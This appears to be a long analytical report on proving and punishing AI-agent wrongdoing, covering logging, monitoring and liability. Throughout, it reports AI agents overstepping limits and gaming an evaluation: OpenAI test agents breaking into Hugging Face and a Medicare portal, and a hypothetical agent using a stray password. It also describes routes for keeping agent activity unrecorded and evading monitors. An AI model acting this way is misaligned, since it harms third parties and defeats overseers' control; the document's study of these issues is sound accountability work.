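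Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

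Even with all these records, the investigators disagreed about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. The break-in was unauthorised either way, but a disagreement like this could decide a case under a law that depends on purpose.

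OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing runs. It says that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and, as Wijk and colleagues report, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If there were 30,000 agents, of which 1,200 misbehaved, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced 1,188 correct flags and 288 false ones. But OpenAI made the claim about its own system after it knew what to look for, and it did not give a false-positive rate.

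That rate matters for OpenAI's new response rule. When an alert is serious enough to page the staff on duty, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June if the alert had counted as serious. But if a monitor wrongly paged staff about 1% of a million mostly harmless runs, they would have to make about 10,000 such decisions, and with that many false alarms they may start to dismiss the real ones.

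## How activity stays outside the record

OpenAI could search millions of its agents' past runs because it had run the agents itself and kept the transcripts. If a retailer ran its purchasing agent on its own computer, the retailer alone would decide whether any transcript existed. A principal who weighs penalties may find it easier to keep an action unmonitored than to get it past a monitor.

### Six routes and the steps they break

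| Route | Step that fails | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Private hardware or an open-weight model | Recording | Duties on companies that rent out computing power |
| An agent that nobody registers | Attribution | Businesses refuse unidentified agents |
| A borrowed identity | Attribution, which leads to the wrong person | Identity checks before high-risk actions |
| Operation from another country | Reporting, and often sanction | Domestic businesses refuse agents without a recognised registration |
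| A task passed to a person or an unlogged service | Recording | Comparison with the other party's records |
| An action divided into parts that each look lawful | Flagging | Combining records that concern the same principal |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an agent built on such a model can run entirely on its owner's hardware. No outside company then has a log that a regulator could request. The owner can also choose a model that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. In Sokhansani's 2025 analysis, which the paper cites, altered models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts and unaltered ones with 19.2%.

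*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that even sophisticated criminals often depend on hosted models, which are convenient and more capable. Losing these advantages by leaving hosted services hinders difficult crimes most, since an importer doesn't need the best model to file a false customs declaration.

Agents can also go unregistered when nobody intends to break the law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, unapproved agents are already in use inside most organisations. A company can scan its employees' machines for them, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) acknowledges that a determined user with administrator rights can evade such a detector.

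Even if a foreign deployer has a complete log and a flagged violation, it may have no duty to report the violation to the customs authority, which may also be unable to collect a fine. A deployer may not need to move abroad to avoid these consequences. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

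Actions divided among several agents or systems are hard to flag even when every part is recorded. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that together keep prices high, although no single agent's conduct looks wrong. A user can also assemble one agent from several companies' systems, none of which does enough to justify monitoring by itself. An investigator would need a shared identifier, like the customer code in the Consolidated Audit Trail, to combine the records.

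### What hosts and counterparties can do

Companies that rent out computing power can notice customers who use a lot of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could ask such customers to prove that they have adopted identifiers, monitoring or logs. This might reach someone who runs thousands of agents in a data centre, but not an importer with one agent on an office computer. It would also reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

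When a business refuses unidentified agents, the rule also covers small operators who need something from that business. A company can adopt such a rule without a new law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. The rule doesn't stop an agent that uses the ordinary website as a person would. A bank could demand proof of human identity for large transfers, but an agent might present forged or stolen documents, and honest customers would have to disclose more about themselves. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the requirement to high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

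The third countermeasure is to compare records. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which the software on each side of a transaction submits a signed record of it, and the system compares the two. If one record is still missing after a grace period, the system notes the failure against both principals, and their contract determines what follows. A retailer that suppressed its record would therefore draw attention to itself. The remaining gaps listed in the paper include collusion and acts with no participating counterparty. Collusion is a realistic worry for the $2,800 purchase because Supplier B wants the sale and the retailer wants the discount.

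Chocron and colleagues propose a comparison that works without help from whoever runs the agent. Suppose an unknown agent is harassing a company's customer service desk.

1. An authorised investigator puts a unique reference code into a reply that the agent will read.
2. The agent passes the reply, including the code, to its language model.
3. The investigator gives the model's vendor the code and the approximate time.
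4. The vendor searches its logs for the code and finds the account responsible.

The search found every code in the researchers' conversation and hacking tests when nothing filtered the agent's input. It is less reliable against an operator who tries to remove the codes. The investigator must also reach the agent while it is still reading messages, so the method can't trace a completed payment.

An investigator also depends on the vendor having kept a log. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Customers may want such limits to protect trade secrets, but a 72-hour limit gives an investigator only three days to request the logs. If an agent runs on private hardware, there is no vendor to request them from.

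### Why a deployer may prefer not to know

A deployer can also stay outside the record simply by not keeping one, without moving or hiding anything. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested agents in the setting of a small licensed firm. In the runs without added controls, the firm could have shown a regulator only a folder of sent emails. The agent's queries left no record, and the 219 ineligible contacts it had assembled and discarded appeared only in a transcript that nobody kept.

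A firm that notices such a gap may have reason to leave it open. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how far American law makes a firm liable for crimes by its human subordinates, even when they disobey express instructions. If courts treat AI agents similarly, a violation that a firm finds in its logs will often be evidence against the firm.

Suppose a firm's agents commit ten violations a year, each carrying a $50,000 fine, and outsiders discover 2% of them. The firm's expected fines are $10,000 a year. A monitor with full logs would reduce the violations to four, but the authority would learn of 30% of those from the records. Expected fines would rise to $60,000, and the firm would also have to pay for the monitor.

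Doubling the fine would make this worse, because the advantage of not looking would grow from $50,000 to $100,000. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on a professional firm as a whole might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen says that prosecutors often need evidence from the firm, and that strict liability of this kind won't induce firms to report themselves.

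Companies in other areas already avoid keeping records that could be used against them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, for example in an engineer's email to a supervisor about a risky design. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes firms burying the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports evidence of this in cyber insurance. The temptation may be stronger with agents, because an engineer can raise a concern by telephone, while an agent that reasons in text leaves a written record of its concerns unless someone discards it.

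Firms do have reasons to keep logs, which can show that an agent refused an illegal request and help staff repair failures. In a synthetic simulation from *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), deployers could diagnose none of their incidents without logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete ones. These benefits probably persuade a firm whose main worry is malfunction. They matter less to a firm that profits from its agents' actions and would rather not have them explained.

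### Rules against missing records

**Mandatory fields** would help the small firm that never thought about logging. Their effect on a reluctant company depends on where the minimum lies. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its expected penalty is

*λF* × *q* × (*p* + Δ)

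where *λF* is the scale of the penalty, *q* the probability of harm, *p* the probability that usable evidence arises from the vendor's records or its customer's monitoring, and Δ the added exposure from independent audits. More auditability costs money and raises *p*, so the vendor meets the required minimum and stops.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without precautions, and the required minimum is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the vendor complies fully, the probability of harm is still 0.37 when customers can't easily switch vendors and nobody audits independently. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. By the same formulas, a minimum of about 0.92 would also remove the harm without audits. The numbers are illustrative, and the model concerns a vendor that takes too little care, not one that deliberately breaks the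 law. A deployer whose own logs are the evidence has the same reason to stop at the minimum, and that minimum is low if the list of compulsory fields is short and omits a payment's recipient and amount.

**An adverse inference** lets a court assume that a missing record would have counted against whoever should have kept it. Once a case has begun, this removes much of the benefit of having lost the log, but it doesn't help anyone discover the violation. If the fine is $50,000 and outsiders notice 2% of unlogged violations, the expected fine is at most $1,000, even if the court always draws the inference.

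**Liability for failing to keep logs** lets an authority inspect for missing entries before it suspects anything else, but carefully chosen gaps are hard to find. If the 10,000 actions in the earlier logging example were payments, and only the ten illegal ones were unlogged, an inspector who picked 50 at random from the bank's records and asked for the matching log entries would have about a 5% chance of finding an omission. The inspector would need to check about 2,600 payments for a 95% chance. Software could compare all 10,000, but only if the bank's records show which payments the agent made.

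The penalty also has to exceed what the firm saves by not monitoring. In the example with ten violations, that is $50,000 a year plus the cost of the monitor, even if the authority inspects every firm. Leniency for firms that report themselves is an alternative, but it would have to be generous. A firm that reported all four remaining violations would be better off only if each cost it less than $2,500, and at that level many violations would be profitable.

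Burnat and Davidson also consider liability based on the harm itself rather than on evidence the vendor controls. This suits harms that victims notice and can trace. It would do little for the rule on certified suppliers, because the harm from one purchase may go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues suggest lighter liability for users who adopt visibility measures, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate.

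Courts may also come to treat a failure to monitor as a wrong in itself. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If that argument succeeds, failing to monitor will become more expensive for developers.

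### When violations move instead of stopping

Suppose all these rules work for agents on hosted services. In the opening customs example, better records and more frequent sanctions raise the expected sanction for a false declaration to about $19,000, well above the $10,000 gain. Suppose also that an unlogged operation costs $50,000 to set up and keeps detection at 2.5%. If half of detected violations still lead to a fine, the expected sanction there is $625, which leaves a gain of $9,375 per declaration. Better logging would then deter an importer who planned one false declaration, but an importer who planned six or more would move to the unlogged operation because the gains would exceed the setup cost.

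The table follows 1,000 violations through such a change, with invented figures.

| | Before | After, if some violators stop | After, if all of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations on logged services | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Violations elsewhere | 200 | 600 | 900 |
| Detection rate on logged services | 20% | 76% | 76% |
| Detection rate elsewhere | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total violations | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
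| Overall detection rate | 16.4% | 12.6% | 9.4% |

In both cases, an authority that looked only at logged services would see a detection rate almost four times as high and 700 fewer violations, even though total violations did not fall in the last column.

Violators can also remain under monitoring and change only the traits that the monitor checks. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models how writers respond to software that detects text written by language models. Each writer decides how much of the work to give a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector penalises text in which some trait, such as the number of telltale words, exceeds a threshold. The researchers prove that introducing the detector never increases the trait. Some writers nevertheless use the language model more, no matter how severe the penalty. They had avoided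 it because the telltale words made their text worse. If the detector also flags what they write themselves, they have to edit either way, and editing removes the language model's main drawback.

A customs monitor could have a similar effect if it flagged inconsistent paperwork instead of false values. Importers would tidy all their declarations, and a false one might then take little more work to prepare than an honest one. Violations would increase, as in the model, only if the importer knew what triggers a flag, could easily remove the trigger, and disliked the inconsistencies even before the monitor existed. The last condition often fails. The purchasing agent, for instance, wants the low price that might expose it. Violations therefore probably don't often increase outright. Flags can fall faster than violations under much weaker conditions, since the flagged trait only has to be easy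 to change.

In the model, detection can't increase use of the language model if the writer can't disguise the trait or wants to keep it. By analogy, customs would do better to check the goods or the unpaid duty than the style of the paperwork. It could also open a random sample of containers each year, regardless of the software used to file the declarations, and count how many declarations were false, so that the count would include importers who had switched software.

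## What must still be proved once an act is detected

Even if an authority finds every violation, through inspections or logs, it must still show that somebody is legally responsible for each one. Suppose the retailer tells its purchasing agent to find the lowest price for packaging. Copy 118 finds a password for Supplier A's server in an old email, logs in and copies a private price list. Its searches overload the server, and Supplier A loses $60,000 while it is down.

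The log is complete and unaltered. It shows which copy acted, what it did and when, and what instructions it had received. It also shows that nobody at the retailer or at the software firm that runs the agent ordered, approved or watched the login. A prosecutor or Supplier A would still need to prove that the login was unlawful, that a particular person or company is the right defendant, that this defendant had the state of mind the offence or claim requires (the fault element), and that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. They would also have to persuade a court to admit the log and accept their reading of it.

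### Whether the login was unlawful, and who made it

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The log shows that information left the server, and Supplier A's accounts can show the loss. Access is harder to prove, because courts disagree about who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing.

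The AI company Perplexity offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a district court found Amazon likely to win a CFAA claim against Perplexity, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result. The assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions. Those servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

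The courts disagreed about which of these facts mattered in law, and a fuller record of the screenshots would not have resolved that. But once a court has settled what a word means, the log's contents can decide the case. If copy 118 ran on the software firm's servers and connected directly to Supplier A's, the log would show it. The firm would then be in a weaker position than Perplexity, because the Ninth Circuit said that direct communication or greater autonomy might lead to a different result. The court's ruling concerned Amazon's chances of success on an early record, and it left other claims, such as breach of contract, open.

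The agent can't be the defendant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits the offence, a word that covers individuals and companies. The software firm can delete copy 118, but a court can't convict it, because without legal personality it can't stand trial, own money to pay a fine or serve a sentence.

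If neither the agent nor the company behind it accessed the server, the user is the only remaining party who could have done so. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's customers. The court worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability and relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

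Several parties may also qualify as the principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and the law of agency, points out that a model's trainer, its host, the developer who adds tools and the user all influence what an agent does. The log can separate some of these influences. It might record that the retailer's buyer wrote "find the lowest price" and the software firm added "use any information in the mailbox". A court would still have to decide whether either instruction makes its author responsible for the login.

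### Whose state of mind counts

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors in CFAA cases to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at the retailer or the software firm knew that copy 118 was logging in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

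The log might contain something that looks like intent. Before it logged in, Copy 118 could have written, "this account isn't ours, but the price list is probably there". If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence against the employee, and it would often count against the company too, since a company can be liable for its employees' crimes. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

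Without that replacement, the legal argument fails at the fault element. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* cites a federal appeals court's holding that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". Copy 118 isn't an employee, so its written reasoning is evidence of how the login came about, not of the company's intention. The article also argues that an AI system's decisions are too opaque to establish what it intended. That objection is less convincing for agents that write out their reasoning, as OpenAI's did, although what they write may be misleading. Even if a court could establish an agent's intention with certainty, it would still need a legal rule that attributes the intention to the company.

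The article gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a struggling hospital tells a billing agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts assigning false billing codes that inflate what the government pays. In the other, a securities firm's trading agent has learned from a version of the US Code that predates the explicit ban on placing orders with the intent to cancel them. It concludes that the practice is legal and places such orders on a large scale. A perfect log would list every false bill and cancelled order. But no human acted "knowingly" or "willfully", as the offences require, and carelessness in training or supervising the agent isn't enough.

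Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a CFAA provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest it might apply to a company that switches off the safeguards on a capable hacking agent and leaves it a route to the internet. Under the provision as quoted, however, recklessness is enough only for the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access, which copy 118's log does not show. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

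The closest precedent may be the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A court upheld the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, although he hadn't directed the individual copies. Schneier on Security asks how the Hugging Face attack is different, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, so he intended the access even if he didn't intend the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had told its agents to attack test targets and had tried to keep them off the internet.

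This defence gets weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to know what its agents might do. But an earlier incident shows that a company knew of a general danger, while the Justice Department's policy refers to the facts of the particular access. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, thinks a company would at least have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. Many American criminal codes require less for recklessness, which they define as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that had seen several break-ins could meet that definition more easily than Calo's.

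### Proving the cause, and using the log in court

The log shows that Supplier A's server failed just after copy 118 searched it. To recover its loss from the software firm in an ordinary negligence claim, Supplier A would usually also have to show that proper care would have prevented the failure. A log can't show this, because it records only what happened. Other parties may also have contributed. In the Hugging Face attack, according to a report from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, the agents exploited unknown flaws in one company's software and a service that another company's customer had left open for anyone to run code on. The law can treat several parties as causes of the same loss, but a defendant would certainly point to the others.

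An expert could restart the same version of copy 118 from the logged situation many times, with and without the missing safeguard, which isn't possible with a person. Suppose it logs in to the server in 40 runs out of 100 without a filter on stray passwords, and in 2 out of 100 with one. If the filter never provokes a login, it would have prevented about 95% of the logins that happened without it. That is well above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil claim, though a criminal court would also require the rest of the case to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. The test requires the original model, inputs and settings, and the developer may have retired the model long before a trial.

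American federal courts also require whoever offers a record to show that it is genuine. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate records and that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. The hash chains and outside anchors described earlier would therefore help in court. The rule against hearsay restricts statements that people made outside court, so it is less likely to exclude an automatic entry such as "10:14, login accepted". An agent's note that "Supplier A gave permission" is harder to admit, because nobody can cross-examine the agent. A judge might accept the note as proof of what copy 118 wrote but not as proof that Supplier A agreed.

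Someone then has to explain the log to the court. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents to read OpenAI's transcripts, and a defendant could challenge conclusions reached that way.

Victims may not have the log. Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that developers hold much of the evidence about how careful they were. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not released the logs he asked for. A victim who sues can ask the court to order disclosure, but must first have enough evidence to bring the case.

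### The same log under five kinds of rule

Intentional offences are only one way to hold a company responsible.

To prove **negligence**, Supplier A would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the software firm failed to take precautions a careful firm would have taken. It wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the login or knew about it.

**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongful acts an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer hired and trained them. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

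**Strict liability** applies to certain activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful, such as keeping wild animals. The owner pays for the harm an animal causes even if its cage had a good lock. Weil argues that frontier AI companies should face a similar rule. A security executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) compares the models to tigers, but he blames an owner for leaving the cage unlocked, which is closer to negligence.

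**Regulatory duties** require a company to take specific steps, such as reporting incidents or confining its agents to approved passwords. A regulator can penalise a breach without proving that anyone intended harm, and often even when no harm occurred. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could work similarly.

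The table applies each rule to copy 118's log, assuming that no special law on agents exists yet.

| Rule | What the claimant or authority must still prove | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional offence | A person intended the login and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | No conviction |
| Negligence | The software firm or retailer was careless, and this caused the loss | Uncertain; $60,000 in damages if proved |
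| Vicarious liability | Someone whose wrongs the law attributes to the company committed a wrong | The claim fails, because the agent isn't an employee and owes no legal duties |
| Strict liability | Running such an agent belongs to a class of activity covered by the rule, and it caused the loss | No payment unless a court or legislature adds agents to the class; then $60,000 |
| Regulatory duty | The company broke a specific duty | A penalty if the duty exists, even if Supplier A lost nothing |

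If the law began to treat agents like employees for this purpose, the vicarious claim would probably succeed, because Copy 118, like the rough bouncer, was doing its assigned job by unlawful means. Weil reaches the same conclusion about OpenAI's agents, which were pursuing a high score on the test OpenAI had set them. But he thinks a company would probably escape liability if its model were pursuing a goal the developers never intended. Who pays could then depend on a log of the agent's reasoning, and the disagreement among investigators about what goal OpenAI's agents were pursuing would matter a great deal.

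A single extra record can also change the results. If the buyer had told copy 118 to use the password in the old email, the buyer would have intended the login, and a prosecutor might be able to attribute that intention to the retailer. If instead a manager at the software firm had read an April test report in which agents used stray passwords in 6 of 200 runs, and had released the product anyway, the negligence claim would be much stronger. The report would add much less support to a charge of intentional access, because the manager would have known of a 3% risk but not of this login.

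An agent's log can only partly settle foreseeability. It can show warning signs in earlier runs, but what the company knew is more likely to be in test reports, emails and published research. The April report, for example, isn't part of copy 118's log. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to a May 2026 paper on the ExploitGym test, published two months before the attack, with OpenAI staff among its sixteen authors. One model completed 210 of the test's hacking tasks, but 90 didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one.

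OpenAI could therefore expect its agents to leave the assigned path. But using a different flaw within a test is very different from attacking another company, and the alerts that OpenAI's staff received in May and June may be better evidence that the attack was predictable. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that it was, but she wrote after it happened, and a court would have to ask what a careful company would have predicted beforehand. Calo expects predictability to become easier to prove in later cases.

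Reasonable care is uncertain for another reason. A log can show that the software firm had no filter on stray passwords, but not whether a careful firm would have had one. Weil points out that developers can't yet verify whether a frontier model will behave as intended, which makes it hard to say what reasonable training and containment involve. The standard should be clearer for copy 118, because restricting which passwords a program may use is an ordinary security measure.

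### Whether existing law is enough

Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. After OpenAI's agents entered a Medicare data portal, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that agents were "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Since an agent can't legally hold intent or knowledge, a prosecutor must prove them against the person or company that deployed it. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

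Others think the law already has the necessary tools. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argues that Amazon's complaint against Perplexity is really about property and contract, for which courts developed principles long before the CFAA. It quotes the legal scholar Greg Dickinson's warning that laws written for a new technology tend to be brittle and to protect established companies. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom the Mondaq article cites, accept that agents have no intentions and conclude that the law should hold the people and companies who use agents to objective standards, such as negligence or strict liability. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat an agent's hacking as an unfair or deceptive practice by its developer.

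Company law may also be more flexible than the American cases suggest. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's fault by showing a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. If the software firm had ignored a series of similar logins, its logs would help show such a culture, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the other elements of the offence.

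The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the first mostly discusses crimes and the second mostly discusses compensation. Supplier A can sue in negligence without any new statute. But agency law was designed for human agents, and part of it doesn't transfer to AI agents. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. An instruction to find the lowest price would plausibly cover calling ten suppliers but not entering one supplier's private server. A human agent who exceeds this authority is liable for doing so. When copy 118 exceeds it, copy 118 cannot pay, so Supplier A bears the loss unless another rule shifts it to the retailer or the software firm.

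### When a complete record helps the defendant

Without a log, a prosecutor might argue that copy 118 was unlikely to raid a competitor's or supplier's price list unless someone told it to. A complete log shows every instruction, so it can disprove this and protect an innocent buyer from a false accusation. The blogger outsideshot, in *Capability Is Not Culpability*, argues that responsibility for the Hugging Face attack depends on what OpenAI told its agents to do and what it failed to forbid. A company with harmless instructions on file could use this argument in its defense.

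Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to relax a safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They say that a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. But if the analysis included a warning that agents would probably escape and the company went ahead, the document would show that the company knowingly took the risk.

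A principal who weighs penalties could exploit the need to prove intent. Suppose Supplier A's price list is worth $10,000 to the retailer and a hacking conviction would cost it $50,000. If the buyer orders the agent to log in illegally, there is a 76% chance of detection and, with the order in the log, a 90% chance that the prosecutor can then prove intent. The expected fine is $34,200. The buyer could instead write "find the lowest price, whatever it takes". If the agent breaks in one time in five, the expected gain is $2,000. Because the log would contain no order to break in, the prosecutor might prove intent in only 2% of detected cases. At the same detection rate, the expected fine is about $150. Better logs would have deterred the buyer from ordering an illegal login, but the agent would still sometimes break in.

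American courts can partly address this by treating a person as knowing a fact if that person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A single vague instruction would rarely prove that. The argument would be much stronger if the logs showed that the buyer had received private price lists after 10 of 50 runs and kept giving the same instruction.

Liability that doesn't depend on intent would deter the buyer more reliably. If the retailer had to pay Supplier A's $60,000 loss after every detected login, the vague instruction would cost it about $9,100 on average, compared with an expected gain of $2,000. A negligence rule would also make the instruction unprofitable if Supplier A could prove carelessness in a little over one in five detected cases.

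## When the authorities know and do not punish

A law deters only if somebody brings a case, whatever the law requires them to prove. Authorities have enforcement discretion, the power to decide whether to act on a violation they know about, and they often decide not to. In 2026, for example, Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites, but by early November the police had not opened a criminal investigation.

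### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an internal agent by asking it to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

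The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

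OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, when it searched billions of past runs for misbehaviour after the July attacks. It waited another 30 days before telling anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check.

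Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports, notified the national cybersecurity agency that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it nine days after the email, and he made the breach public on 24 September.

| Step | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | OpenAI kept records of the agent's run | 0 |
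| Flagging | OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs | About 54 |
| Attribution | OpenAI knew the agent was its own, and later told the government | About 54 for OpenAI, 84 for the government |
| Reporting | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 84 |
| Sanction | No criminal investigation as of early November | Not reached |

OpenAI carried out the first four steps itself. The government had not noticed the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If OpenAI had stayed silent, the government might never have found out. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer, acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

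### Why no prosecution followed

Ministers at first sounded as though a case was likely. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* reported Albanese as saying there would "obviously be legal consequences". A taskforce was to consider whether to refer the matter to the police. In early November, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) told a parliamentary inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime. It saw no need for further action "at this stage", according to Information Age.

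The fourth step therefore succeeded only in part, because the breach was public knowledge but nobody had formally reported it to the police as a crime. Services Australia, the obvious agency to report it, declined in September to say whether it would.

An earlier Australian case shows how much an investigation can depend on a referral. In *Opening Statement Budget Estimates*, AFP commissioner Kershaw explained why his force had not investigated a tax matter sooner. The tax office asked the police for advice in 2018 and gave them some documents, on the understanding that they would consult it before doing anything more. The police replied that they had too little information to assess the matter. They didn't receive a report of a crime until May 2023, almost five years later.

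It's unclear how far discretion explains the Medicare outcome, because the law may not have covered the intrusion at all. Government sources told the broadcaster ABC early on that OpenAI had probably not broken Australian law, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. A prosecutor would also have had to prove the fault elements against people who hadn't ordered the intrusion. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly.

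Even with a provable offence, the authorities could have given several reasons for leaving it alone.

Authorities may not punish an offence they know about if they consider the harm minor. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Police with limited staff would usually prioritise a theft of patient records over the viewing of file names. But officials may judge the harm before they know all the facts. Marles also said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", but the documents released in November describe a failed attempt to get non-public data at one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare. Dana McKay, a computing researcher in Melbourne, objected that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent.

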